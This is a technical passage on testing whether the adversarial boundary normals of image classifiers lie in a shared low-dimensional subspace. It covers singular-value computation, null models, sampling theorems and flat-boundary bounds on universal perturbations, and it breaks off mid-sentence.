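Scaling each vector to length 1 gives every input the same weight. The analyst then decides whether to subtract the average normal from every column before computing the singular values, as standard principal component analysis does. Many software packages subtract it automatically.

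Let m be the average of the n normals. The uncentred matrix is C = NNᵀ/n, and the centred one is C − mmᵀ. For any unit vector u, uᵀCu is the average squared projection of the normals onto u. The centred matrix gives the variance of those projections, uᵀCu − (u·m)². If every normal has the same large component along u, the average squared projection is large but the variance is zero, so centring removes a direction that the inputs share.

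The amount centring removes can depend on the mix of classes. In a two-class linear classifier, the normal is w/‖w‖ for inputs on one side of the boundary and −w/‖w‖ for inputs on the other. If a share q of the inputs is on one side, the largest eigenvalue of C is 1 for any q, but the largest eigenvalue of the centred matrix is 4q(1 − q). For the same classifier, the centred value is therefore 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if all the inputs come from one side.

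Dohmatob and colleagues give both a centred and an uncentred formula, but their theorem about the leading eigenvectors requires the uncentred one. The theorem concerns how much of the gradients' length lies in a subspace. Its proof sets the sum of the first k eigenvalues equal to the average squared length of the projections, and this equality holds only for the uncentred matrix. The choice could make a large difference because they use only inputs on one side of the boundary, the case in which centring can do the most damage.

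Their bound still holds with the centred matrix, but it is weaker than it needs to be. The average squared projection onto any subspace is at least as large as the variance within it, so the centred eigenvalues can only understate the captured energy.

The uncentred matrix is the right choice for measuring shared weak directions, because captured energy is an average squared projection. The average normal m is still worth reporting separately, because the singular values don't show whether the normals agree in sign. If each normal points from its input towards the boundary, a large ‖m‖ means that many normals agree in sign as well as in direction. For n unrelated random directions, ‖m‖² is about 1/n.

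### Computing the singular values

With 10,000 inputs of 150,000 dimensions each, N has 1.5 billion entries and takes up 6 GB in single precision, at 4 bytes per number. The matrix NNᵀ would have 22.5 billion entries and take up 90 GB in single precision or 180 GB in double.

The analysis does not require building NNᵀ, because the smaller n × n matrix G = NᵀN has the same non-zero eigenvalues, σ_1², σ_2² and so on. G has only 100 million entries, which take up 0.4 GB in single precision or 0.8 GB in double. The entry in row a and column b of G is the cosine of the angle between normals a and b.

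To see why the eigenvalues agree, suppose v is a unit eigenvector of G, so NᵀNv = σ²v. Multiplying both sides by N gives NNᵀ(Nv) = σ²(Nv), so Nv is an eigenvector of NNᵀ with the same eigenvalue. Its length is σ, and dividing by σ gives the left singular vector:

u = Nv/σ.

Even N doesn't have to fit in memory. One can split its rows into ten blocks of 15,000 pixels (0.6 GB each), compute the n × n matrix for each block, and add the results.

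Forming G squares the singular values, so rounding errors make the smallest ones unreliable. In single precision, this affects values below a few ten-thousandths of σ_1. The largest values, which matter most here, are much less sensitive to rounding, and double precision solves most of the problem.

If there are more inputs than dimensions, NNᵀ is the smaller matrix. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions each, it takes about 75 MB in double precision.

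### Summarising the spectrum

Plots of singular values are hard to compare across studies, so it helps to report a few numbers as well. Let p_i = σ_i²/n be the share of total energy along the i-th direction, so that the shares add up to 1.

The captured energy s_k is the sum of the first k shares. Three other statistics condense the whole spectrum into an equivalent number of directions:

- The intrinsic dimension is 1/p_1. Kamath and colleagues define it as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest.
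- The participation ratio is 1/Σ p_i².
- The effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), the exponential of the entropy of the shares, with zero shares left out.

If the energy is spread equally over D directions, all three equal D. For uneven spectra they can differ greatly.

In an invented spectrum for n = 1,000 normals, the first squared singular value is 200, the next 99 add up to 300, and the rest add up to 500. Then s_1 = 200/1,000 = 0.2 and s_100 = (200 + 300)/1,000 = 0.5. The other statistics depend on how the energy is spread within each group. If the last group has 900 values and the energy is spread equally within each group, each of the 99 middle values is about 3.03 and each value in the last group is about 0.56.

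| Statistic | Value for the invented spectrum |
|---|---|
| Captured energy of the first direction, s_1 | 0.2 |
| Captured energy of the first 100 directions, s_100 | 0.5 |
| Directions needed to capture 90% of the energy | 820 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 24 |
| Effective rank | 333 |

One could describe these normals as having 5, 24, 333 or 820 dimensions, depending on the statistic. The participation ratio is low almost entirely because of the first direction. Removing that direction and rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 1 raises the ratio from 24 to about 539. The effective rank gives more weight to the many small values. A single "dimension" is therefore a poor summary, and it is better to report s_k for several values of k alongside any other statistic.

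The participation ratio can be computed without a decomposition, because the sum of σ_i⁴ equals the sum of the squared entries of G. The ratio is n² divided by that sum, so its reciprocal is the average squared cosine over all pairs of normals, including each normal paired with itself. Captured energy also takes little computation when k is small, because the total energy is n and only the k largest singular values are needed.

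These statistics don't show how the energy is distributed among the inputs. A value of s_1 = 0.2 could mean that every normal is about 63 degrees from u_1, since the squared cosine of that angle is 0.2, or that a fifth of the normals lie exactly along u_1 and the rest are perpendicular to it. In the second case, a short vector along u_1 might fool the network on only that fifth of the inputs. A histogram of the squared projections, (u_1·ν_i)², distinguishes the two cases.

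### Measuring captured energy on new inputs

The final step tests the subspace on the inputs set aside at the start, because s_k overstates how well the subspace fits other normals. The same search and checks produce a normal ν for each of these inputs. The energy captured by the subspace is the average of ‖U_kᵀν‖² over these inputs, where U_k is the matrix whose columns are u_1 to u_k.

The correction can be very large. For 1,000 random directions in 150,528 dimensions, the first 100 singular vectors capture about 11% of the energy of the directions used to compute them, but only 100/150,528, or less than 0.1%, of the energy of new random directions. All 1,000 singular vectors together capture 100% of the energy of the original directions by construction, but still less than 1% of the energy of new ones.

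Unlike the fooling rate in the CaffeNet test, captured energy on new inputs doesn't depend on margins or curvature. It still needs a baseline, because even unrelated images can share some structure. The choice of null model determines how much of the captured energy can be attributed to the network.

### Pseudocode

In the code below, `FIT` holds the inputs used to compute the subspace and `TEST` holds those set aside.

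```
split the inputs at random, class by class, into FIT and TEST

for each x in FIT and TEST:
    i = label(x)
    r = shortest perturbation from two or more searches
    shorten r until x + r lies on the boundary
    j = label just beyond x + r
    g = gradient of (f_j - f_i) at x + r
    if cosine(r, g) is below the chosen threshold:
        search again, or record a failure and skip x
    nu(x) = r / length(r)

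N = matrix with columns nu(x), x in FIT      # do not subtract the mean
n = number of columns of N
G = transpose(N) * N                         # n by n
lambda, V = eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of G, largest first

p = lambda / n
s_k = p_1 + ... + p_k
participation_ratio = 1 / sum(p_i^2)
effective_rank = exp(-sum(p_i * ln(p_i)))    # skip zero values

for a = 1 to k:
    u_a = N * v_a / sqrt(lambda_a)
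U_k = matrix with columns u_1, ..., u_k
test_energy = average of length(transpose(U_k) * nu(x))^2, x in TEST
```

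## How can real structure be told from an artefact?

The baseline determines which explanations a result can rule out. The number of inputs and the accuracy of the normals also affect the singular-value curve, and both can create the appearance of structure or hide real structure.

### The uniform baseline

The usual baseline is the one that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for CaffeNet: random directions from the unit sphere, with every direction equally likely. Random-matrix theory predicts the result. For n such directions in d dimensions, with n smaller than d, nearly all the singular values lie between

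1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d).

For n = 10,000 and d = 150,000, √(n/d) is about 0.26, so the values run from 0.74 to 1.26.

The spread in the singular values comes from many small chance alignments. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.0026 here, which is negligible for a single pair. But the first singular vector can align slightly with many of the 10,000 directions at once. Even so, it captures only 1.26²/10,000 of the energy, or about 0.016%.

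The prediction can hold even when the entries of the matrix don't follow a bell curve. *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019) cites the Bai–Yin law, which covers the extreme singular values of random matrices with more general distributions. But the law requires independent entries, and neighbouring pixels in a smooth image are far from independent.

Any collection of smooth images will therefore look lower-dimensional than the uniform baseline. Suppose we make 10,000 directions by randomly mixing only the 972 smoothest wave patterns, 18 horizontal by 18 vertical in each of three colour channels. The directions have 972 singular values between about 2.2 and 4.2, and the rest are zero. Their plotted curve would start more than three times as high as the uniform one and reach zero after less than a tenth of the columns, even though no classifier was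 involved.

Even a very weak shared direction is enough to raise the first singular value above the random baseline. For n = 10,000 and d = 150,000, the standard formula gives a threshold of about 0.003% of the energy, and a direction that captures this much would be 89.7 degrees away from a typical normal. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) explains that eigenvalues well beyond the edge of the random range reflect structure in the data, while those just past the edge can still be noise. A first singular value clearly above 1.26 is therefore strong evidence that the normals aren't uniformly random, but very weak evidence that many inputs share a weakness.

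### Stricter null models

A stricter null model keeps more of the properties of real normals and removes only the one being tested. The table lists the uniform baseline first, then four stricter models. A limited search found no published run of three of the four, so those three are suggestions, not established practice.

| Null model | Explanation that it tests | Published runs on stacked directions |
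|---|---|---|
| Uniform random directions | Chance | CaffeNet (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) |
| Random fields with the normals' frequency spectrum | Smoothness | None found |
| Untrained network with the same architecture | Architecture | Small two-layer network (Dohmatob and colleagues) |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | Training as such, without meaningful labels | None found |
| Linear classifier with the same classes | Number of classes | None found |

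#### Random fields with the same frequency spectrum

A Fourier transform splits each normal into waves of different frequencies and orientations. One builds the null model by keeping the strength of every wave, shifting each wave by a random amount, and recombining the waves. Using the same shifts in all three colour channels preserves the relations between colours. The randomised normals are as smooth as the originals, but their patterns fall in random places.

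With enough inputs, the real normals always concentrate at least as much energy in k directions as these fields do. The waves are one possible set of directions, and the first k singular vectors are the best possible set. The evidence therefore lies in the size of the excess. If the excess is small, the shared subspace still exists and an attacker could still use it, but smoothness is enough to explain it. (Why normals might be smooth in the first place is a separate question.)

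The closest published test is in *SRAP* (2026), which designs perturbations that protect photographs against face-swapping. It compares the singular values of a perturbation, treated as a grid of pixels, with those of the same perturbation after its pixels are shuffled. Shuffling destroys smoothness along with all other spatial structure, so this null model is more like the uniform baseline than the random fields. *SRAP* also cautions that counting the singular values above a random-matrix threshold is not a test of statistical significance.

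Without a null model, noise can look structured. Liu and colleagues rebuilt individual perturbations from the top 20% of their singular values and treated the result as further support for their low-rank claim. But in a large square matrix of pure noise, the top 20% of singular values hold about 54% of the energy.

#### An untrained network

An untrained network with random weights shows how much structure the architecture produces by itself. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, which restricts its gradients even before training. The comparison should use the same inputs for both the trained and untrained networks, and repeat the untrained case with several random draws of the weights.

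Dohmatob and colleagues ran a toy version of this test on simulated data, using a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units. The largest eigenvalue dominated before any training, so a dominant eigenvalue after training would not show that training had created it in that network. They tested LeNet only after training, so the LeNet result has no untrained baseline.

An untrained network often gives nearly all inputs the same few labels. Its normals then come from boundaries between only a few pairs of classes, which can concentrate them in a few directions for reasons unrelated to the architecture. This can be detected from the record of class pairs.

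#### A network trained on shuffled labels

One control is to train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, using the same architecture and training procedure. Shuffling removes any connection between an image's content and its label. If this network's normals are as concentrated as those of the network trained on the true labels, useful features are not needed to explain the concentration.

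The closest published experiment is in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022), which tests whether the singular vectors of the first hidden layer's weights look random in networks trained with 0%, 40% and 100% random labels. With correct labels, the vectors for the largest 14.3% of singular values did not look random. Randomizing all the labels made the vectors look only somewhat more random. This suggests that training can leave a good deal of structure even when the labels are meaningless, although normals may behave differently from weights.

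#### A linear classifier

The last null model is a linear classifier trained on the same images and labels. Its normals can be found without a search, and they span at most L − 1 dimensions for L classes. The two models are best compared by the energy captured on new inputs at each k up to L − 1. If the captured energy is lower for the deep network than for the linear classifier at every k, the low dimension of the network's normals is not specific to deep networks.

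### How many inputs are enough?

Since n normals span at most n dimensions, a small sample always looks low-dimensional. The n energy shares add up to 1, so the k largest add up to at least k/n. With 64 inputs, the first ten directions capture at least 15.6% of the energy of the normals they were computed from, even if those normals are all perpendicular. For the same reason, the intrinsic dimension and the participation ratio can't exceed n. Two studies with different numbers of inputs can therefore report different dimensions for the same network.

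Captured energy on new inputs has no such floor. A simple check is to compute it with the subspace fitted to 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 inputs, keeping k fixed. If it is still rising at 8,000, the sample was too small to find the best subspace.

#### The sampling theorem

Kamath and colleagues prove that the top singular vector of a modest sample can be close to the one for the whole population of inputs. For each input, let ν be the unit direction that a fixed attack gives. Let M be the average of ννᵀ over the population, λ its largest eigenvalue, v the corresponding eigenvector, and r = 1/λ the intrinsic dimension.

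Their Theorem 4.2 makes two assumptions:

- The m sampled inputs are independent draws from the population.
- The second-largest eigenvalue of M is at most (1 − γ)λ, so the gap below λ is at least γλ.

Then for any ε smaller than γ, a sample of

m = O(r log d / ε²)

inputs gives a top eigenvector within a distance ε/γ of v, with constant probability. O(·) hides a fixed factor that the theorem doesn't specify. The two vectors agree only up to sign, as eigenvectors always do.

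The proof has two main steps. The first is matrix concentration, which extends the law of averages from numbers to matrices. For any one direction, the average squared projection over a random sample is close to its population value, because independent errors tend to cancel. Matrix concentration guarantees this for every direction at once, with an error of at most ελ. Covering every direction adds only a factor of log d to the required sample size. Going from CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions to ImageNet's 150,528 therefore increases the required sample size by about half, if r stays the same.

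The second step uses the gap between eigenvalues. Suppose the top two eigenvalues of M are 0.20 and 0.19, and sampling adds an error of 0.01 to the off-diagonal entry that links their eigenvectors. This error turns the top eigenvector by about 32 degrees. If the second eigenvalue is 0.05 instead, the same error turns it by only about 4 degrees. When two directions capture nearly the same energy, a small error can mix them. The proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds the angle by the size of the error divided by the gap.

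For example, suppose the top direction captures 20% of the energy of ImageNet normals, so r = 5, and the second captures half as much, so γ = 0.5. Setting ε = 0.1 puts the measured direction within about 11 degrees of the true one. The required number of inputs is then about 6,000 times the unspecified factor.

In practice, Kamath and colleagues needed far fewer images than the theorem requires. On ImageNet, the top singular vector from 64 images fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 about as often as those from 128 or 1,024 images. They acknowledge that the theorem is weaker than their observations. In the example above, it would give no guarantee for 64 images, even if the unspecified factor were 1.

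Equal fooling rates don't show that the three samples gave the same direction, though. The gap is needed to identify v, but not to find a direction that captures nearly as much energy. If the sample's error is at most ελ in every direction, its top eigenvector captures at least (1 − 2ε)λ of the population's energy, with or without a gap. Each sample could therefore give a different mixture of the top few directions, and all of these mixtures could work about equally well.

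#### Directions further down the spectrum

The theorem covers only the first direction. Extending it to the first k directions would require a gap after the k-th eigenvalue, but a smoothly falling spectrum may have no clear gap. In that case, choosing the first 100 directions rather than 90 or 110 is a convention.

Weaker directions are also harder to estimate. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* explains that the measured eigenvector lies in a cone around the true one when its eigenvalue is far enough above the noise, and that below that threshold it carries no information about the true one. With 10,000 inputs in 150,000 dimensions, and the remaining energy spread evenly, the cone's angle is about 6 degrees for a direction that captures 1% of the energy and about 48 degrees for one that captures 0.01%.

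Stability can be tested directly. *SRAP* compares the leading subspaces of attacks that start from different random points, and finds that their alignment, relative to a baseline, peaks at about 45 dimensions. For boundary normals, one could split the fitted inputs at random into two halves, compute a subspace from each, and measure the principal angles between the two subspaces. For two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces, the average squared cosine of those angles is about k/d, or 0.0007 for k = 100 on ImageNet.

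### Decay, energy and containment

Three different claims can hide behind the phrase "low-dimensional normals":

- **Decay:** the singular values fall faster than those of a null model.
- **Energy:** a few directions capture most of the normals' total squared length.
- **Containment:** most individual normals lie close to the subspace that those directions span.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred directly from the decay in the singular values of CaffeNet's boundary normals that the normals lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Decay alone doesn't establish this stronger claim, which later theory depends on. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that classifiers with flat boundaries are vulnerable to small universal perturbations if their normals approximately lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

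Singular values can decay even when the normals are not contained in a low-dimensional subspace. For example, 10,000 normals in 150,000 dimensions could each have 10% of their squared length in a shared ten-dimensional subspace, with the total across inputs spread evenly over its ten directions. The other 90% of each normal's squared length would lie along a direction of its own, perpendicular to the shared subspace and to every other normal's own direction.

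The shared parts add 0.1 × 10,000/10 = 100 to each of the first ten squared singular values, and the private parts add 0.9 to every squared singular value. The spectrum is therefore:

| Position | Squared singular value | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100.9 | 10.04 |
| 11 to 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

In this case, the first ten singular directions capture only 10% of the energy, and every normal is about 72 degrees away from the subspace they span, so the claims about energy and containment both fail. A plot of the singular values would still look dramatic, because the first ten are about eight times the maximum for uniform directions and the curve then drops by a factor of more than ten.

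High captured energy does imply some containment. Suppose a subspace captures a share s_k of the energy, and call a normal "far" if its projection onto the subspace is shorter than α. Each far normal has more than 1 − α² of its squared length outside the subspace. The average over all normals is only 1 − s_k, so the share of far normals is at most

(1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

Theorem 1 of Dohmatob and colleagues, which they state for gradients, gives a lower bound on the fraction of normals whose projection onto the subspace has length at least α. If s_k = 0.9, at least 72% of the normals have a projection of at least 0.8, so they lie within 37 degrees of the subspace. If s_k = 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing at α = 0.8, and at α = 0.5 it guarantees only that at least a third of the normals lie within 60 degrees.

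The bound applies to the full population of normals, and Dohmatob and colleagues explicitly leave out the error from estimating the subspace from a sample. Projecting new normals onto the estimated subspace avoids this problem. The median and tenth percentile of the projection lengths directly measure how well the subspace contains the normals. For comparison, the typical projection length onto a random subspace is √(k/d), or 0.026 for k = 100 on ImageNet.

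### Errors that create or hide structure

**Attack bias** occurs when the search favours certain patterns whatever the classifier's boundary looks like, so the subspace changes with the search. One can test for this by computing the subspace from one search's normals and measuring how much energy it captures from another search's normals on new inputs. If it captures much less than it does from the first search's own normals, part of the structure comes from the method. Kamath and colleagues may have seen this effect, since their images of top singular vectors looked different for FGSM. A search that begins with random noise should also use different noise for each input, because shared noise could leave the same trace in every column.

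**Unconverged normals** have a low cosine similarity with the boundary gradient, and the perturbations that produced them often still change the label when shortened. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues scaled down DeepFool's perturbations for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the fooling rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length. If the perturbations were truly minimal, the rate would fall as soon as they were shortened.

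Running a more accurate search on the same inputs shows how these errors affect the spectrum. Captured energy rises if the errors were hiding structure and falls if they were creating it.

**Image resizing** can limit the rank. Enlarging a 32 by 32 colour image to 224 by 224 pixels adds no information, so perturbations computed on the small image and then enlarged span at most 3,072 of the 150,528 dimensions. If resizing is the cause, the singular values drop to zero immediately after the 3,072nd, which matches the number of values in the small image.

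The limit can also come from inside the classifier. If its first step averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels, the gradient is the same for all four pixels in a block, and the normals span at most 37,632 dimensions. This is a real property of the classifier, but it does not come from training. Shrinking the normals to save memory is a different mistake. It removes their fine detail and makes them look smoother than they are, so repeating the analysis at full size will change the captured energy.

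**Class imbalance** causes most of the columns to come from a few boundaries. If this inflates the first singular value, the value will fall when each pair of classes contributes the same number of normals. The effect can be large even with balanced inputs, if many classes have the same neighbour. Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 classes with orthonormal weight vectors, and the sample contains one input from each class except class 1. If all 999 inputs are nearest to the boundary with class 1, every normal contains the weight vector w_1, and the first singular direction captures just over 50% of the energy. With one input for every pair of classes, it would capture 0.1%.

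When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added a universal perturbation to ImageNet photographs, GoogLeNet assigned photographs from most classes to a few "dominant labels". If those labels are also on the far side of many photographs' nearest boundaries, they could account for part of the shared structure in the normals. Grouping the normals' squared projections onto u_1 by the label on the far side would show how much.

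## When does a shared subspace guarantee a shared weakness?

Suppose the boundary normals of a network pass every test for artefacts, and nearly all of them lie close to one 100-dimensional subspace. There may still be no short vector that an attacker can use to change most labels. If the normals point along 100 perpendicular directions within the subspace, a vector along one of those directions runs parallel to every boundary whose normal points along one of the other 99. A vector that crosses most of the boundaries has to be longer.

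Three sets of theorems address this question. They all assume flat or nearly flat boundaries, but they give the attacker different amounts of freedom, which affects what one can conclude about universal perturbations.

### The flat-boundary theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved the basic result in their 2017 analysis of universal perturbations. It makes three assumptions:

- **Equal margins.** Every input has a margin of 1, so r(x) is the same as the boundary normal and all lengths are in units of the margin.
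- **Containment.** There is an m-dimensional subspace S such that the projection of r(x) onto S has length at least 1 − ξ for almost every input x.
- **Flatness.** For almost every x and every vector v of length at most ρ, if |r(x)·v| ≥ 1, then either adding v to x or subtracting it changes the label.

Let e be about 2.718, and set

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)).

Then some vector of length at most ρ is a universal direction for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs.

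The flatness assumption doesn't require the boundary to be strictly flat. It allows boundaries that bend towards the input, because the label may change before v reaches the flat approximation of the boundary. The assumption is still demanding, because it has to hold out to a distance of ρ, which can be many margins. Over that whole distance, the original label must not reappear on the far side of the boundary.

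Containment can be quite loose because ξ refers to length, not squared length. With ξ = 0.5, every normal could be 60 degrees from the subspace, with only a quarter of its squared length inside it, and the guaranteed vector would be only twice as long as with ξ = 0. But the containment assumption has to hold for almost every input.

### Why a random vector is good enough

The proof draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S and shows that, on average, v works on a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs.

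A vector v works on an input if adding or subtracting v changes the input's label. The share of inputs that v works on, averaged over all draws of v, equals the chance that a random v works on a given input, averaged over all inputs. So it is enough to find this chance for a single input x.

Since v lies in S, the part of r(x) outside S adds nothing to r(x)·v. The part inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. If t is the component of v/ρ along that part, then |r(x)·v| ≥ ρ(1 − ξ)|t|. By the flatness assumption, v works on x whenever

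|t| ≥ 1/(ρ(1 − ξ)) = δ/√(em).

t is one coordinate of a random unit vector in m dimensions, so its typical size is 1/√m. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a lemma about random projections to show that |t| falls below δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. A random v therefore works on x with probability at least 1 − δ, so on average it works on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs. At least one v must do as well as this average, and that v is the theorem's universal direction.

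A direct calculation shows how much slack the lemma leaves. For m of at least 3, the probability density of t is highest at zero, where it is at most √(m/2π). The range from −δ/√(em) to δ/√(em) has width 2δ/√(em), so t falls inside it with probability at most

(2δ/√(em)) × √(m/2π) ≈ 0.48δ.

The failure rate is less than half of what the theorem allows, and a vector about half as long would do.

The argument also shows that good vectors are common. The share of inputs on which v fails averages at most δ, so at least half of the vectors drawn fail on a share of at most 2δ. An attacker who knew the subspace would not need to search it carefully to find a good vector.

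### How the length grows with the dimension

The table gives the lengths for δ = 0.2 and ξ = 0, which means v has to work on 80% of inputs and the normals lie entirely in the subspace. The last column comes from the exact distribution of t and doesn't depend on how the normals are arranged within the subspace.

| Dimension of the subspace, m | Length in the theorem (margins) | Length at which a random vector works on 80% of inputs on average (margins) |
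|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 12 |
| 100 | 82 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 261 | 125 |
| 150,000 | 3,200 | 1,500 |

The last row is for normals that fill the whole input space of an ImageNet network. Confining them to 100 dimensions makes the vector about 39 times shorter, since 39 is roughly the square root of 1,500. This reduction is how the flat model explains why universal perturbations are much shorter than random noise with the same effect.

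Choosing v carefully can shorten it further, but in general its length still grows as √m. Suppose equal numbers of normals point along each of 100 perpendicular axes. To have a component of 1 along 80 of the axes, v must have a length of √80, or about 9 margins. If the normals are instead spread evenly over every direction in the subspace, all vectors of the same length work equally well, and the attacker needs the full 39 margins.

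The theorem can be very loose when the normals are more concentrated than this. For a two-class linear classifier, m is 1 and the theorem gives a length of 8.2 margins, although a vector one margin long in the direction of the weight vector works on every input. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, whose normals span up to 999 dimensions, the theorem gives about 261 margins.

The normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes, so the guaranteed length on ImageNet would be more than 261 margins. At about 52 per margin, the earlier estimate for CaffeNet, that is more than 13,000. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations with a length of only 2,000, and concluded that the flat model only partly explains the vulnerability of deep networks.

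This conclusion may well be right, but a large upper bound is weak evidence for it. The theorem uses only the dimension of the subspace, not how unevenly the normals may be spread within it. A network could have flat boundaries, normals that span 5,000 dimensions, and a universal perturbation far shorter than the theorem's bound if most of the normals lie mainly along a few of those dimensions.

#### Unequal margins

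The equal-margin assumption is mostly a convenience. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the extension is straightforward, and the proof above supplies it. If x has margin M(x), a random vector of length ρ fails on x with probability at most √(em) M(x)/(ρ(1 − ξ)). Averaging this over the inputs replaces M(x) with the mean margin M̄, so the required length is

ρ = √(em) M̄ / (δ(1 − ξ)).

A few inputs very far from the boundary could make M̄ large. Leaving them out of the average lowers the guaranteed fooling rate by at most their share of the inputs.

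### From captured energy to a fooling rate

The captured energy s_k, computed from the singular values, is an average over inputs, but the flat-boundary theorem requires almost every normal to be close to the subspace. Theorem 1 of Dohmatob and colleagues helps to relate the average to this requirement. As the discussion of containment showed, at most a share (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²) of the inputs can have normals whose projection onto the subspace is shorter than α. If s_k = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this bound is 0.2/0.75, or about 27%.

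The 27% figure can't be improved from s_k alone. If 73% of the directions lie in the subspace and the other 27% have projections just under 0.5, the captured energy is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, which is almost exactly 0.8.

Combining the two theorems gives a guarantee for a fixed vector. Suppose that 100 directions capture 80% of the energy of the boundary normals, that all margins are 1, and that the boundaries are flat. At least 73% of the normals then have a projection of at least 0.5. A random vector of length √(100e)/(0.2 × 0.5), or 165 margins, works on average on at least 80% of the corresponding inputs, which is at least 59% of all inputs.

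Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace V "adversarially viable" at level α if the gradient direction has a projection of at least α onto V for all but a fraction q of the inputs. They prove that viability gives a lower bound on the fooling rate when the margin and the smoothness of the network also meet certain conditions.

#### Adding the margin

Suppose a two-class network has score difference F, and F is positive at an input x. An attacker restricted to perturbations in V can move from x against the projection of ∇F(x) onto V. At first, F falls at a rate p equal to the length of this projection, which is at least α‖∇F(x)‖ for a well-aligned input. If F kept falling at this rate, it would reach zero after a distance F(x)/p.

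Dohmatob and colleagues call the ratio F(x)/‖∇F(x)‖ the margin. It is the length of DeepFool's first step and equals the true distance to the boundary only if F is linear, so "estimated margin" is a safer name. By this estimate, the attacker has to move at most 1/α times the margin, which for α = 0.5 is at most twice as far as an attacker who can use the whole input space.

#### Adding smoothness

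The rate of fall changes as the attacker moves, and the theorems need a limit on how much. Theorem 3 assumes that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. After the attacker has moved a distance s, the score difference is then at most

F(x) − ps + Ls²/2.

This expression reaches zero if p² ≥ 2LF(x), and it does so within a distance of 2F(x)/p, twice the distance for a flat boundary.

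For example, let F(x) = 1, ‖∇F(x)‖ = 1 and p = 0.5. With L = 0, the attacker reaches the boundary after 2 units. With L = 0.1, it takes at most 2.8 units. With L = 0.2, the expression reaches a minimum of 0.375 at s = 2.5, so the attacker is not guaranteed to reach the boundary.

To state the result for all inputs, let g be the share whose gradients are shorter than some value β. If the attacker may move a distance ε, and ε is at most αβ/L, the fooling rate is at least

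(share of inputs with an estimated margin of at most αε/2) − q − g.

Suppose that 90% of inputs have an estimated margin of at most 1, no gradient is shorter than β, and the subspace is the one above with α = 0.5 and q = 0.27. Moving 4 units then gives a fooling rate of at least 63%, as long as the gradient changes by at most β/8 per unit of distance.

Theorem 5 suits ReLU networks better, because their gradients jump between tiles and so have no finite L. It assumes instead that the gradient changes by at most θ within a radius R. The score difference then falls at a rate of at least p − θ, and (α − θ/β)ε replaces αε/2 in the bound for any ε up to R.

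The published version of the paper, from 2023, is the one to cite for this bound, because the earlier preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues has 1 − θ/(αβ) in place of α − θ/β. The preprint's expression can't be right, because it doesn't depend on the alignment α when the boundary is flat (θ = 0), yet moving within a subspace at 60 degrees to the normal doubles the distance to a flat boundary.

Alignment is also necessary in some cases. Theorem 4 covers convex functions F, for which the region the attacker wants to reach is also convex. If no gradient direction has a projection onto V longer than α, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with an estimated margin of at most αε. For these classifiers, an attacker can't make up for poor alignment through the curvature of the boundary.

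#### One vector per input

These fooling rates use Dohmatob and colleagues' definition, which counts an input as fooled if any vector in V of length at most ε changes its label. The attacker can therefore choose a different vector for each input.

An attacker who can choose a new vector for each input can use much shorter vectors. If all the normals lie in a 100-dimensional subspace, the boundaries are flat, and every margin is 1, then this attacker needs vectors of length 1. A single random vector from the same subspace needs a length of about 39 to work on 80% of inputs. The theorems are therefore a good explanation for attacks that search a small subspace afresh for each photograph, which Dohmatob and colleagues set out to explain. They apply to universal directions only when V has one dimension, and we can infer little about s_1 from a large s_100.

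#### Which networks satisfy the conditions?

Dohmatob and colleagues verify the conditions for two kinds of ReLU network. The first has random weights in every layer except possibly the last. The second has two layers and stays in the "lazy regime", in which training barely changes the weights from their random starting values. They say they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks.

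The result for random weights is also asymptotic. It requires the width of every layer to be at least (log of the largest width)^(40M), where M is the number of layers. For two layers of equal width, and taking the unspecified constant as 1, the required width is about 10^216.

For trained networks, the support is experimental. Dohmatob and colleagues report that measured fooling rates were always above the predicted lower bounds for LeNet on the MNIST digits 0 and 8, an adversarially trained LeNet, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. But for the LeNet predictions they set θ to 0 and R to infinity, which treats the network as exactly flat. The results are evidence that a flat approximation doesn't overestimate the fooling rate for these networks, but the plotted curves are not proven bounds.

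#### Shared weakness without a shared subspace

A universal perturbation can exist without a shared subspace. The preprint includes a theorem, absent from the published version, about inputs spread uniformly through a ball that forms one decision region. The normals to the ball's surface point equally in every direction, so no small subspace contains them.

Even so, any fixed vector of length ε moves at least a fraction 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of the inputs out of a ball of radius 1. In 150,528 dimensions, a vector about 1% as long as the radius moves 90% of them out, because nearly all the volume of such a ball lies very close to its surface, and the surface curves towards every input. Photographs are not spread uniformly through a ball, so little about image networks follows directly from this example. But it does show that a universal perturbation is not by itself evidence that the normals share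 a subspace.

### One direction and its sign

Kamath and colleagues prove a theorem that is closer to universal perturbations because it concerns a single direction. Let A(x) be the perturbation that some attack computes for x, and let ε be the length of the longest such perturbation. As in their sampling theorem, ν is the unit direction of A(x), v is the top eigenvector, and λ is its eigenvalue, the share of energy that v captures. They assume that whenever A(x) changes the label of x, so does any perturbation that reaches at least as far in the direction of A(x). They note that a positively curved boundary satisfies this.

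In the notation used here, their Theorem 4.1 states that for any α below √λ, the perturbation

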